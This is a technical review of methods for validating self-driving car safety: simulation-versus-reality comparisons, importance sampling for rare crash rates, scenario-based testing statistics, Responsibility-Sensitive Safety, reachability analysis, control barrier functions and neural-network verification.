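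Mixed reality reproduced the number of real failures in every row of the table, but the samples are small. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 16% to 84%, so the real and mixed-reality rates could still differ widely. The small samples also make it less certain that simulation overstated the modular system's reliability. If the true failure rates were equal, a difference as large as four failures in eight runs against none in eight would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The test with exact obstacle positions makes chance a less likely explanation.

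The results also come from a car driving at well under one metre per second with no moving traffic, and from a simulator that was not photorealistic. The researchers expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but of a different magnitude. The experiment shows that each kind of error can happen and what can cause it, but it gives no error rate that a taxi company could apply to its own simulator.

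### Checks against full-size vehicles

Evidence from ordinary road driving is more encouraging, though it doesn't concern crashes. *Sim2Val* (2025) recreated events from road tests of an end-to-end system, such as junctions, bends and stops, in simulation. For each event, the simulator replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the software drive for eight. Measurements such as how well the car kept to the centre of its lane and how close it came to the nearest road user were highly correlated between simulation and reality.

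A high correlation is useful for comparing situations, but simulated and real results can still differ. If a simulator always placed the car 20 centimetres closer to the lane centre than it would really be, the correlation would be perfect, yet a car that crosses the line in reality might stay inside it in simulation. Eight seconds also gives errors little time to build up.

Near the limits of a car's handling, the differences can be much larger. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares 98 simulated runs of a manoeuvre that turns a car to face the opposite way with tests on a real car steered by a robot. The simulated and real paths had similar shapes, but the simulated car rotated at up to 208 degrees per second and the real one at up to 40. The simulated car rotated in a burst of about 1.3 seconds, whereas the real car rotated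 at a nearly constant rate throughout the manoeuvre.

A developer who compared only the paths would have concluded that the simulator was accurate. If a controller relied on turning five times as fast as the real car, it could then pass an emergency test in simulation and fail it on the road. Stunts are an extreme case and provide little evidence about everyday driving, but emergency swerves also push a car toward its limits.

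*Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares common simplified models of a car with a detailed vehicle model and with data from a full-size self-driving car. According to the paper, the vehicle model itself affects how the controlled car behaves, so developers who test their algorithms on different models cannot fairly compare the results. Real tests are also an imperfect reference, because unpredictable disturbances can make the same car's results differ from day to day.

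According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), minor modelling inaccuracies can propagate through a simulation and significantly change its outcome. The paper also says that methods that add virtual objects to real driving to multiply the mileage need the same validation as a full simulation.

Checking how well a simulator predicts crashes would take many matched simulated and real runs. Even if the simulator missed no real failures in 300 representative pairs, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence bound that it could miss one in up to 1% of situations. That may be good enough for choosing between two planners, but it is far too loose for a bound at the level of human driving.

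### How far engineers and assessors trust simulation

People who test these systems share many of these doubts. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers and sent some of them follow-up questions. In about 51% of the follow-up responses, respondents said simulation may fail to capture real conditions such as changing light and sensor noise. In 30% of those responses, they stressed a lack of dynamic simulation, and some people who test vehicle control wanted more precise models of the car's motion.

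The 51% is a share of the follow-up responses, not of all 100 participants. Liao and colleagues asked 27 people several follow-up questions each, so a few sceptics could have changed the figure substantially. They recruited participants through personal contacts and emails to software contributors, and 59% of participants worked at research institutes. The survey is better evidence of what testers worry about than of how many distrust simulation.

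Despite doubts about simulators, most practitioners still rely on closed-loop simulation before real-world deployment, Liao and colleagues report. Industry participants were more likely to focus on real-world testing and academics on simulation, probably because of cost and safety.

Assessment bodies accept simulation only if someone checks it against reality. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues' mapping, United Nations guidelines recommend that developers compare virtual tests with physical ones and justify any conclusion that goes beyond the situations they compared. A new sensor, retrained software or an updated simulator can make some of those comparisons outdated.

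Euro NCAP, the European organisation that rates new-car safety, also combines virtual tests with physical checks. Its procedure allows idealised perception, in which the software receives correct information about its surroundings. Such a test can show whether the car reacts properly to an obstacle it has detected, but it would not have revealed the late detections that made the small modular car fail half its runs in the hard layout.

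## Estimating rare crash rates from simulated tests

Serious failures would be rare even in a perfectly accurate simulator, which makes their rate hard to estimate. Suppose a car fails in one simulated run in a million. With plain sampling, in which situations come up as often as in ordinary traffic, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 1/√(Np), where N is the number of runs and p is the true rate. Reducing this error to 10% takes 1/(p × 0.1²), or 100 million runs, of which about 100 end in failure. A 10% standard error is almost the same precision as RAND's 20% margin at 95% confidence, which requires observing 96 deaths.

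A statistical method called importance sampling can reach this precision with far fewer runs.

### How importance sampling works

The tester draws dangerous situations more often than they occur in ordinary traffic, then corrects for having done so. Let x stand for everything that varies between runs, such as where the vehicles start and how the other drivers behave. Ordinary traffic produces x with probability p(x), and the tester draws it with probability q(x). Each failure then counts as p(x)/q(x), its weight, instead of as 1:

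estimated failure rate = (sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failed runs) / N

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one of every 1,000 ordinary runs. The tested car crashes in 1% of these cut-ins and in no other runs, so its crash rate is one in 100,000. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the tester would probably see no crash. If the tester instead makes half of the 10,000 runs cut-ins, about 50 end in a crash. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, because cut-ins now occur 500 times as often as in ordinary testing. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, which is again one in 100,000.

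For the one-in-a-million failure, an ideal scheme might make failures occur in 10% of runs and give each failure the same weight, 0.00001. The relative error after N runs would then be √(0.9/(0.1N)), which falls to 10% after 900 runs instead of 100 million.

Equal weights are hard to achieve. If a few failures have much larger weights than the rest, the estimate depends mostly on whether those few are sampled, and the tester needs more runs. A perfect scheme would draw only failures, in their natural proportions, and a single run would give the exact rate. Building one would require knowing the failure rate in advance, so practical methods search for an approximation.

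### A simulated motorway in California

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the method to complete driving systems that use neural networks. They simulated a 2-kilometre stretch of the I-80 motorway with the tested car and five others. To approximate ordinary traffic, they trained networks to imitate the human drivers in public recordings from that road. For each run, they randomly drew the vehicles' starting positions, headings and speeds, along with 404 numbers that determined how the other drivers behaved.

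The software found dangerous situations by simulating a batch of runs, picking out the most dangerous 1%, shifting the sampling probabilities toward runs like those, and repeating the process. The resulting traffic boxed in the tested car, and the vehicles behind it drove 20% faster.

The researchers counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would meet if both kept their current speed, fell below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds. Their estimates therefore include extremely close calls as well as crashes. Importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling, both for a system that used lidar and for one that used camera images.

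For the lidar system, they checked the estimates against 1.3 million plain runs. The table gives dangerous runs per million, with standard errors.

| Time to collision below | 1.3 million plain runs | 100,000 importance-sampled runs | 100,000 plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
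| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

Importance sampling helped most with the rarest events and not at all at 0.20 seconds. At 0.19 seconds, its estimate was 19% below the one from 1.3 million plain runs. The difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

The comparison also leaves out the runs used in the search, 500,000 for the lidar system. Had the researchers used all 600,000 runs for plain sampling, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.5 per million, half the standard error from importance sampling. For the camera system, whose runs took about 15 times as long, the search used only 20,000 runs, and importance sampling was more precise even with those included.

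### Training the surrounding traffic to be dangerous

A group at the University of Michigan reduced the required testing much further. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues found that adding a few hostile moves to otherwise normal traffic can greatly reduce the test miles required. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide which vehicle should make such a move, and when.

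The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning. Most moments in traffic carry no risk, and the network learns nothing about crashes from them, so the researchers removed them from the training data. In one experiment, this discarded 99.3% of time steps. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while the same network trained on all the data did not.

They then used 400-metre simulated runs on a two-lane highway to estimate a driving system's crash rate to within 30%. Plain sampling needed 190 million runs, or about 47 million miles. With the trained traffic, the estimate needed an average of 91,000 runs, or about 23,000 miles, which is 2,100 times fewer. The same traffic, without retraining, reduced the number of runs about a thousandfold for a second driving system. In a simulation of a busy German roundabout, the number of runs fell from 8.91 million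 to 3,760.

To check the highway estimate, Feng and colleagues simulated 234 million plain runs and 3.15 million with the trained traffic. The car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million plain runs and 3.21 of every thousand runs with the trained traffic, so each crash in the trained traffic counted, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. After weighting, the two methods agreed on the overall crash rate, the types of crash and the speeds at impact. This is a much stronger check than the one on the simulated motorway, but the plain runs contained only about 37 crashes, so an error of much less than a third in the overall rate could have gone unnoticed.

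The weights were also far from equal. Plain sampling reached the required precision after about 30 crashes, while the trained traffic needed about 290.

The researchers also tested a real car on a highway track and a city-street track, surrounded by virtual traffic that responded to its movements. They report that, across their experiments, their method reduced the amount of testing needed by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000.

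They call their estimates "unbiased", meaning that the estimates have the same average as plain simulation. They also say the results can represent real-world safety because they built the simulated traffic from recordings of ordinary driving. The sampling method does not support this second claim. If simulated drivers brake sooner than real ones, importance sampling will produce the same wrong crash rate as plain simulation, despite being 2,100 times faster.

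### What has followed in 2025 and 2026

The Michigan group now proposes that independent assessors use the method. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part examination. The first part is a competency test that resembles a human driving test, with set tasks such as following a car or responding to a cut-in. The second uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate before large-scale deployment. It can also count crashes that the tested car provokes between other vehicles, which Waymo's published comparison omits. Neither part requires access to the developer's software.

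Other researchers are trying to make simulated danger more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) warns that simulators tend to produce crashes with unrealistic behaviour, motion and frequencies. Its simulator looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the other vehicles. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) select test cases from a very large study of ordinary driving so that the set is representative but still includes the high-risk extremes.

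*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures the share of all possible situations that is dangerous for a car, without considering how probable each situation is. This does not require the traffic data needed to estimate p(x), but it cannot give a crash rate. Suppose one car crashes in 2% of possible situations, all extremely rare, and another crashes in 1%, all common. The second car has the better score but will crash more often. The paper shows that weighting each situation by its probability turns its measure into the crash rate.

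### When the search misses a type of failure

Importance sampling can fail without any visible sign. Suppose a car's simulated failure rate is 10 per million runs, of which 4 involve cut-ins and 6 involve pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vans. The tester's search finds the cut-ins and concentrates on them, so the pedestrian failures come up one-tenth as often as in ordinary traffic. In 10,000 runs, the tester has a 99.4% chance of seeing no pedestrian failure, in which case the estimate will be about 4 per million, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

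The estimate is still correct on average, because in the rare test that includes a pedestrian failure, that failure has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate by 1,000 per million. But a developer who runs the test once will probably see no pedestrian failures and get an estimate that is too low. If the sampling scheme can never draw these failures, the estimate is too low even on average.

Feng and colleagues saw this kind of underestimate in one version of their training method. The traffic caused more crashes as training went on, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. A growing number of crashes therefore does not prove that the search is working. The low estimate at 0.19 seconds in the motorway study may have a similar cause, although O'Kelly and colleagues do not discuss it.

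As a precaution, the tester can keep drawing some runs from ordinary traffic. If these make up a tenth of the total, no run's weight can exceed 10. But to show with 95% confidence that failures outside the search occur in fewer than one run in a million, the tester needs 3 million ordinary runs without such a failure, by the same rule of three that applies to road miles. That is practical in a fast simulator, but a limit of one in a billion would take 3 billion runs.

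To get a certified upper bound, the tester more cautiously counts every situation as a failure until test results show that it is safe. Suppose a tested car avoids a crash when another car cuts in 10 metres ahead at a closing speed of 5 metres per second. If larger gaps and lower closing speeds can only make the situation easier, this pass shows that every cut-in with at least that gap and at most that closing speed is safe. After enough passes, the tester adds up the probability, in normal traffic, of all the cut-ins not yet shown to be safe. The failure rate cannot be higher than this total, even if the search never found the worst failures. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) seeks certificates for systems whose inner workings the tester cannot see.

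The bound depends on the assumption that a car that is safe in one situation will also be safe in easier ones. Neural networks can violate this assumption. For example, a car might brake correctly for a van 10 metres ahead but mistake the same van for an overhead sign at 30 metres.

### Whether to test by scenario or by mile

Most developers divide driving into kinds of scenario, such as cut-ins, left turns and pedestrian crossings, and test a selection of each kind rather than estimate crash rates in this way. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) points out that a developer can cover every kind of scenario on a list and still not know the remaining risk.

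To measure that risk, they define the probability of failure per scenario as the chance that a car fails in a scenario drawn at random from its actual service. With θᵢ for the failure probability within one kind of scenario and wᵢ for that kind's share of driving, the overall probability is

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

Scenario tests measure the θᵢ, but a developer also needs the shares to calculate θ. The shares describe the car's exposure, so they have to come from data on real traffic.

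Zhao and colleagues also ask whether scenario-based testing finds more of the faults that matter than driving on real or simulated roads without choosing which situations arise. They compare the two methods for a car with a single fault, which engineers repair perfectly as soon as a test reveals it, and find that neither method always leaves the car safer than the other does.

Suppose a developer has a budget of 10,000 tests and a list of 100 kinds of scenario, and tests each kind 100 times. The fault affects only one kind, in which the car fails 2% of the time. The chance of finding the fault then depends on how common that kind is in ordinary driving:

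| Share of driving | Failures caused by the fault | Chance of finding it by scenario | Chance of finding it by mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 scenarios | 87% | 18% |
| 10% | 1 in 500 scenarios | 87% | almost 100% |

Scenario-based testing is much better at finding the rare fault. But the common fault causes a hundred times as many failures, and scenario-based testing has a 13% chance of missing it, because 99 of every 100 tests cover scenario types it does not affect.

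The number of faults found is a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many such faults can improve safety less than repairing one that causes a failure every five years.

### From a simulated rate to a bound on real roads

All these methods estimate how often the car fails in the simulator. To turn that into a performance bound for real roads, a developer has to add an allowance for the reality gap:

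real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + gap

Here the gap is the rate of false confidence. The inequality always holds because the simulator either reproduces or misses every real failure.

The gap between the simulated and real death rates is hard to bound because it has to be about as small as the target rate. Suppose a developer wants to show that a car causes no more deaths than the human benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and simulation gives a rate of exactly 0.5. The gap can then be no more than 0.59 per 100 million miles. If the developer assumes nothing else about the simulator, the only way to bound the gap is to drive real miles, recreate each one in simulation, and look for deaths that the simulator missed. This takes about 508 million miles without a missed death, according to the failure-free mileage formula.

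Testing the same car directly on the road takes 275 million miles. Using the simulator makes the task harder, because the simulated crash rate of 0.5 accounts for nearly half of the allowed rate. Even if the simulated rate were zero, validating the simulator would take the full 275 million miles.

The same approach is feasible for more common events. If the target is the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles and simulation gives half that rate, the developer needs about 7.8 million matched miles. RAND's fleet of 100 cars could drive them in just over four months.

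Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated estimate and an on-road estimate into three parts: sampling error in the simulation, the simulator's bias, and sampling error on the road. Running more simulations reduces only the first. They propose judging whether a simulator is good enough by checking that the two estimates agree to within a chosen tolerance at a chosen confidence level.

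In one illustration, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). To pass, the simulator must be shown with 95% confidence to match the road rate to within 2 percentage points. The first results give only 83% confidence, and doubling the number of simulated runs raises this to 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and just passes. The developer then simulates 50,000 scenarios and gets a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the simulated near-miss rate.

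This narrow interval applies only to the near-miss rate in the simulator. Adding the 2-point tolerance to its upper end gives a real near-miss rate of up to about 5.0%. The 500 road scenarios alone give a 95% interval with almost the same upper end, so on this reading the 50,000 simulated runs have not tightened the bound. The 5.0% figure is also approximate, because the tolerance applies to the difference between the estimated rates rather than the true rates.

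The check can mislead when it is applied to deaths. A small road sample will almost certainly contain no deaths, and neither will the matching simulation, so the two will agree whether or not the simulator is accurate. Zhao and colleagues accept this limitation. They treat a failed check as good evidence that the simulator or the road sample is unrepresentative, but say that a pass must be combined with evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models. They leave the question of how to combine the two to future work.

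A developer can avoid the mileage problem only by making a further assumption about the simulator, for example that the real death rate is never more than twice the simulated one. A simulated rate of 0.5 would then be enough to show that the real rate is at most 1, but the developer would have to justify the factor of two. Near misses are common enough to measure the factor for them, but applying it to deaths assumes that the simulator is equally accurate for both.

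### Simulation-gap functions

Another approach compares simulated and real motion instead of crashes. If a simulated car is never more than 20 centimetres from where the real car would be, a planner that always leaves 30 centimetres of clearance in simulation will not hit anything in reality. Every moment of driving provides data on this position error, so measuring it does not require waiting for crashes.

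Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, developed a method of this type. A simulation-gap function gives, for every state of a machine and every command it might receive, an upper limit on the average error of a model over the next fraction of a second. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a dense grid of states, such as positions and headings.
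2. From each state and for each command, they calculate one step with a simple mathematical model and simulate the same step 1,000 times in a detailed simulator with random disturbances.
3. They fit a function that lies above the difference between the model and the simulator's average at every grid point.
4. They add one margin for states between the grid points and another for the error in averaging only 1,000 runs.
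5. They design a controller that works even if the model is always wrong by the full amount that the function allows.

Despite its title, the paper studies the gap between a mathematical model and a simulator, and it uses no real-world data. It assumes that the simulator closely approximates reality, which a developer would need to prove, and leaves measuring the gap with real data to future work.

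The method also needs two assumptions. The random disturbances must have limited variance, and a small change in the starting state must cause only a proportionately small change in the next one, a property called Lipschitz continuity. The researchers estimated both limits from simulated data and multiplied the variance by about ten as a safety margin. Smooth motion usually satisfies the continuity assumption, but contact does not, because a wheel that just clips a kerb can end up in a very different place from one that just misses it.

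The method was tested in simulation on a pendulum and a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. An earlier version of the method, which ignored random disturbances, produced a TurtleBot controller that hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new controller hit none in 1,000. By the rule of three, this gives 95% confidence that it collides in fewer than 0.3% of simulated runs from the starting position tested.

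The formal guarantee is weaker than this result because it covers only the average path, which meets the safety requirement with 95.95% confidence for the TurtleBot and 93.8% for the pendulum. An average path can pass safely between two obstacles even if individual runs hit one or the other. The confidence figures also seem too high, because the proof limits the chance of an error at a single state and command, while a path passes through many.

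Extending the method to traffic would be difficult. A TurtleBot has three state variables, and collecting data on it took 8.7 hours. Describing twelve vehicles by position, heading and speed takes 48 variables, and a grid with only ten values for each would have 10⁴⁸ points. The method is better suited to a single component, such as the car's response to steering and braking.

### Whether the Sim2Real-AD guarantee can be measured

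In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy, the network that chooses the car's path and speed, entirely in the CARLA simulator and then installed it in a full-size Ford E-Transit van. Software converts the van's camera images into simple overhead maps of the road, like those used in training. A separate controller turns the policy's choices into steering and speed commands.

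They also proved what they call a transfer guarantee:

real reward ≥ simulated reward − C₁ε − C₂k − C₃δ/(1 − γ)²

The policy learned to maximise the reward, a score that combines progress, safety and other goals. The error in the converted maps is ε, the error in following the chosen path is k, and δ measures how much the maps from real driving differ overall from those in training. The discount factor γ, 0.98 in this study, sets how much future rewards count.

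Unlike simulation-gap functions, this theorem concerns the step from simulation to reality. But it limits the loss of expected reward, not the crash rate, and a policy could make up for an extra crash by driving faster or more smoothly the rest of the time. It is also useful only if somebody can measure the quantities in it:

| Quantity | Can a developer measure it? |
|---|---|
| Error in the converted maps (ε) | Only by making accurate maps of real scenes for comparison |
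| Path-following error (k) | Yes, in short calibration drives |
| Difference between real and training maps (δ) | Samples can show that it is large, but hardly that it is small |
| Sensitivity of the policy to its input (in C₁) | A safe upper limit is possible, but usually very loose |
| Sensitivity of the reward to the van's state (in C₁ and C₂) | Only if the reward never jumps |
| Largest possible reward (in C₃) | Yes, the designers choose it |

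The reward includes a collision signal, which Huang and colleagues treat as changing smoothly. But a signal that switches from "no collision" to "collision" jumps, and the theorem does not apply to signals that jump.

The term with δ is the biggest problem. With γ at 0.98, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies it by 2,500. Once δ exceeds 0.02, the permitted loss is larger than the difference between the best and worst possible total rewards, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For δ to be that small, real and training maps would have to be so alike that even the best possible classifier could correctly guess which source a map came from only 51% of the time. The paper gives no value for δ, but one below 0.02 seems very unlikely. Each map has over half a million entries, and in a test on 200 simulated images, the areas marked as road in the converted maps overlapped the correct ones by only 35%.

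The path-following term also quickly becomes loose. At the van's top test speed of 15 km/h, a constant curvature error equivalent to a bend with a one-kilometre radius gives a sideways error of up to 31 metres after a minute. The van would correct its steering long before then, but the theorem doesn't account for this.

On the road, the better of two policies completed 18 of 20 trials following another vehicle, 16 of 20 avoiding a stationary obstacle and 15 of 20 at a stop sign. A safety driver had to intervene in four of the stop-sign trials. In simulation, the same policy had completed only 8 of 30 runs, on longer routes with dense traffic and traffic lights. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the real trials were much easier. The results therefore cannot be used to check the theorem, which compares real and simulated performance on the same task.

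## What mathematical proofs about driving can guarantee

Engineers can also prove statements about driving without simulating it. A proof that a car always keeps enough distance to stop covers every speed and gap, including combinations that no test has produced. The guarantee applies only when the proof's assumptions are true, so its value on real roads depends on how often they are true there.

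### The rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known proof of this kind belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017. They started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They turned it into five rules for a car:

1. Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
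2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on the right of way if someone else has taken it.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

Each rule has a mathematical version. For the first, the worst case is that the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as the model allows while the car behind is speeding up. The car behind keeps speeding up for its whole response time and then brakes only as hard as it must. The smallest safe gap is

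d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it then applies, and B is the hardest braking of the front car. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the smallest safe gap is zero.

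Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car responds in half a second, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² in that time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 65.4 metres before stopping and the front car travels 25, so the safe gap is about 40 metres. The table shows how the gap depends on the assumed values.

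| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 58.8 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m |
| Response takes 0.6 seconds instead of 0.5 | 43.5 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The last row is the safest choice, but a car that always stayed more than three seconds behind the vehicle ahead would disrupt normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, because each one reflects a decision about what drivers may assume of one another. Researchers are also still studying the response time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that hand some of their computing to other machines, where communication delays can lengthen the response.

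### How the proof covers a whole drive

The gap formula covers a single emergency. To cover a drive of any length, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction:

1. The car sets off only when its gap to the vehicle ahead is safe.
2. While the gap stays safe there is no collision, because the gap has to become unsafe before it can reach zero.
3. If the gap becomes unsafe, the car limits its acceleration during the response time and then brakes at b or harder, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The gap was equal to d when the danger began, so the car cannot hit the vehicle ahead in the meantime.
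4. The car now has a safe gap again, or it is stationary and waiting for one. The argument then repeats from an earlier step.

Traffic in neighbouring lanes requires a second safe distance, measured sideways. Two cars can collide only if both distances are unsafe, and the self-driving car responds in whichever direction became unsafe last. If a car in the next lane drifts too close, for example, the self-driving car must stop any sideways movement toward it. It works out its response to each road user separately and applies the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these responses never conflict. Adding a rule that a car must speed up when someone approaches fast from behind would break the proof, because the car might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

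They proved their results by hand. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof for movement along the lane, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Its method also carries the proof over from the mathematical model to program code, which the researchers ran in simulation to look for disagreements with the model.

### What RSS promises

RSS guarantees that a car will not cause a crash, where causing a crash means breaking the rules just described. If every road user followed them, there would be no crashes. On real roads, a car that follows them perfectly can still be in crashes that others cause, and others seem to have caused most of Waymo's crashes in the insurance institute's study.

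Some crashes are not clearly anyone's fault under the rules. If a car follows another at a safe distance and the car ahead swerves at the last moment to reveal a stationary vehicle, the following car may be unable to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the following car assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front of it, so the following car has broken no rule. Without this assumption, a car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 10 m/s² would have to stay at least 45 metres behind to be safe, which they consider incompatible with normal motorway driving.

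The fifth rule requires the following car to swerve if it can do so without hitting anyone else. Mobileye's web page *responsibility sensitive safety* adds that avoiding a crash takes priority over rules about lane lines and shoulders.

To get a crash rate from this guarantee, a regulator would still have to find out how often other people break the rules near the car, and how often the car can avoid a crash when they do.

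### Computing everywhere other road users could go

Reachability analysis is a more general approach. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) defines it as rigorously computing every state a system can reach within a limited time. For driving, the theorem is that a car will not collide with other road users during the planned period if its planned path avoids every position they could occupy at each moment.

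If another car is travelling at 15 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s², it will be between 14 and 36 metres further on after two seconds, and between 14 and 84 metres after four. A planner that has to avoid that whole range may find no way to merge.

*Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes the common practice of shrinking these ranges by excluding positions that a driver could reach only by breaking traffic rules. If the speed limit in the example is 18 metres per second, the four-second range shrinks to between 14 and 70.5 metres. This adds the assumption that the other driver obeys the limit.

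*Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) cites work that demonstrated how to check lane changes on a real Cadillac SRX as it drove. *SanDRA* (2025) uses reachable sets to check the driving decisions of a large language model. It predicts the most likely movements of other vehicles to rule out manoeuvres that would break traffic rules, but it checks safety against every position those vehicles could reach.

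The computation has to finish before the car needs the result, which limits the size of the traffic scene it can cover. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) gives the example of two automated cars cutting into each other's paths, and describes real-time verification in complex environments as still infeasible. Systems that run during driving use approximate sets of positions. An approximation preserves the guarantee if it includes every position in the exact set, but it makes the car more cautious than necessary.

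### Keeping the car inside a safe set

A control barrier function is a formula h that measures how far the car is from danger. It is zero or more in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The theorem, as *Safe-SDL* (2026) puts it for automated laboratories, is that a system which starts in the safe set stays there for all future time. This holds if the controller always obeys a condition on how fast h may fall:

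rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The condition allows h to fall quickly when the car is far from danger, but less and less as it gets closer, and not at all when h reaches zero. (In general, a function of h can replace the constant α.)

For a car in traffic, h could be the gap to the car ahead, minus 5 metres, minus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 40 metres, h is 40 − 5 − 30 = 5. If the car ahead is travelling at 18 metres per second and α is 0.4 per second, the condition rules out any acceleration above zero. If the planner then outputs 1 m/s², a *safety filter* replaces this with the nearest permitted command, which is zero acceleration. If the car ahead is travelling at only 12 metres per second, the filter commands braking at 4 m/s².

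The filter only corrects commands, so it can work with a planner that nobody understands in detail. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that practical end-to-end systems will need such mechanisms and notes that developers can add them without giving up learned planning.

The theorem does not apply if the condition requires something the car cannot do. If a vehicle travelling at 6 m/s pulls out 40 metres ahead, the condition in the example requires braking at 8 m/s². If the car can brake at only 6 m/s², no command it can carry out satisfies the condition, so this h is not a valid barrier function for that car. *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that the method's success depends on having a valid barrier function, and finding one is often the hard part.

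Researchers had applied the method to adaptive cruise control by 2014. Recent driving examples are still small. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) constructs a valid function for a car with two vehicles ahead of it by assuming that those vehicles brake as hard as they can, then combines it with a second function for the speed limit. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) presents a filter that keeps a vehicle within road boundaries of any shape.

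### Verifying a neural network

None of these methods can show whether a neural network has interpreted a camera image correctly. Neural-network verification addresses part of that problem by proving that the network's output stays within a calculated range for every input in a given set.

Most tools use bound propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. For example, a very small network might take an input s between 0 and 1. One neuron calculates 2s − 1 and another 1 − 2s, each replaces a negative result with zero, and the output is their sum. Each neuron's result lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges puts the output between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two results are never both positive. Splitting the input range at 0.5 and bounding each half separately gives the correct maximum. Splitting tightens the bounds but takes more computing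 time, and the number of pieces can grow very fast in a large network.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied the method to steering in the CARLA simulator. Their networks turned camera images into steering commands, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 miles per hour. On each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, in fog, at night and in low sun.

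At many points along each road, the researchers captured a clear image and another from exactly the same position with fog, darkness or low sun. They then calculated a bound on how much a network's steering could change across all blends of the two. They certified the network for a condition if the average change along the road stayed within a limit of about 0.8 degrees of steering. The calculation took minutes for the 133 positions on the arterial road, where testing just ten strengths of the condition at each position would have meant checking 10¹³³ combinations.

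Excluding clear conditions, where the result was trivial, the researchers tested 12 cases. The simulated car stayed in its lane in all five cases they certified and left it in five of the seven they did not certify. In the other two, it stayed in its lane, but the network would have exceeded the limit if the fog or darkness had varied in strength along the road in the worst possible way.

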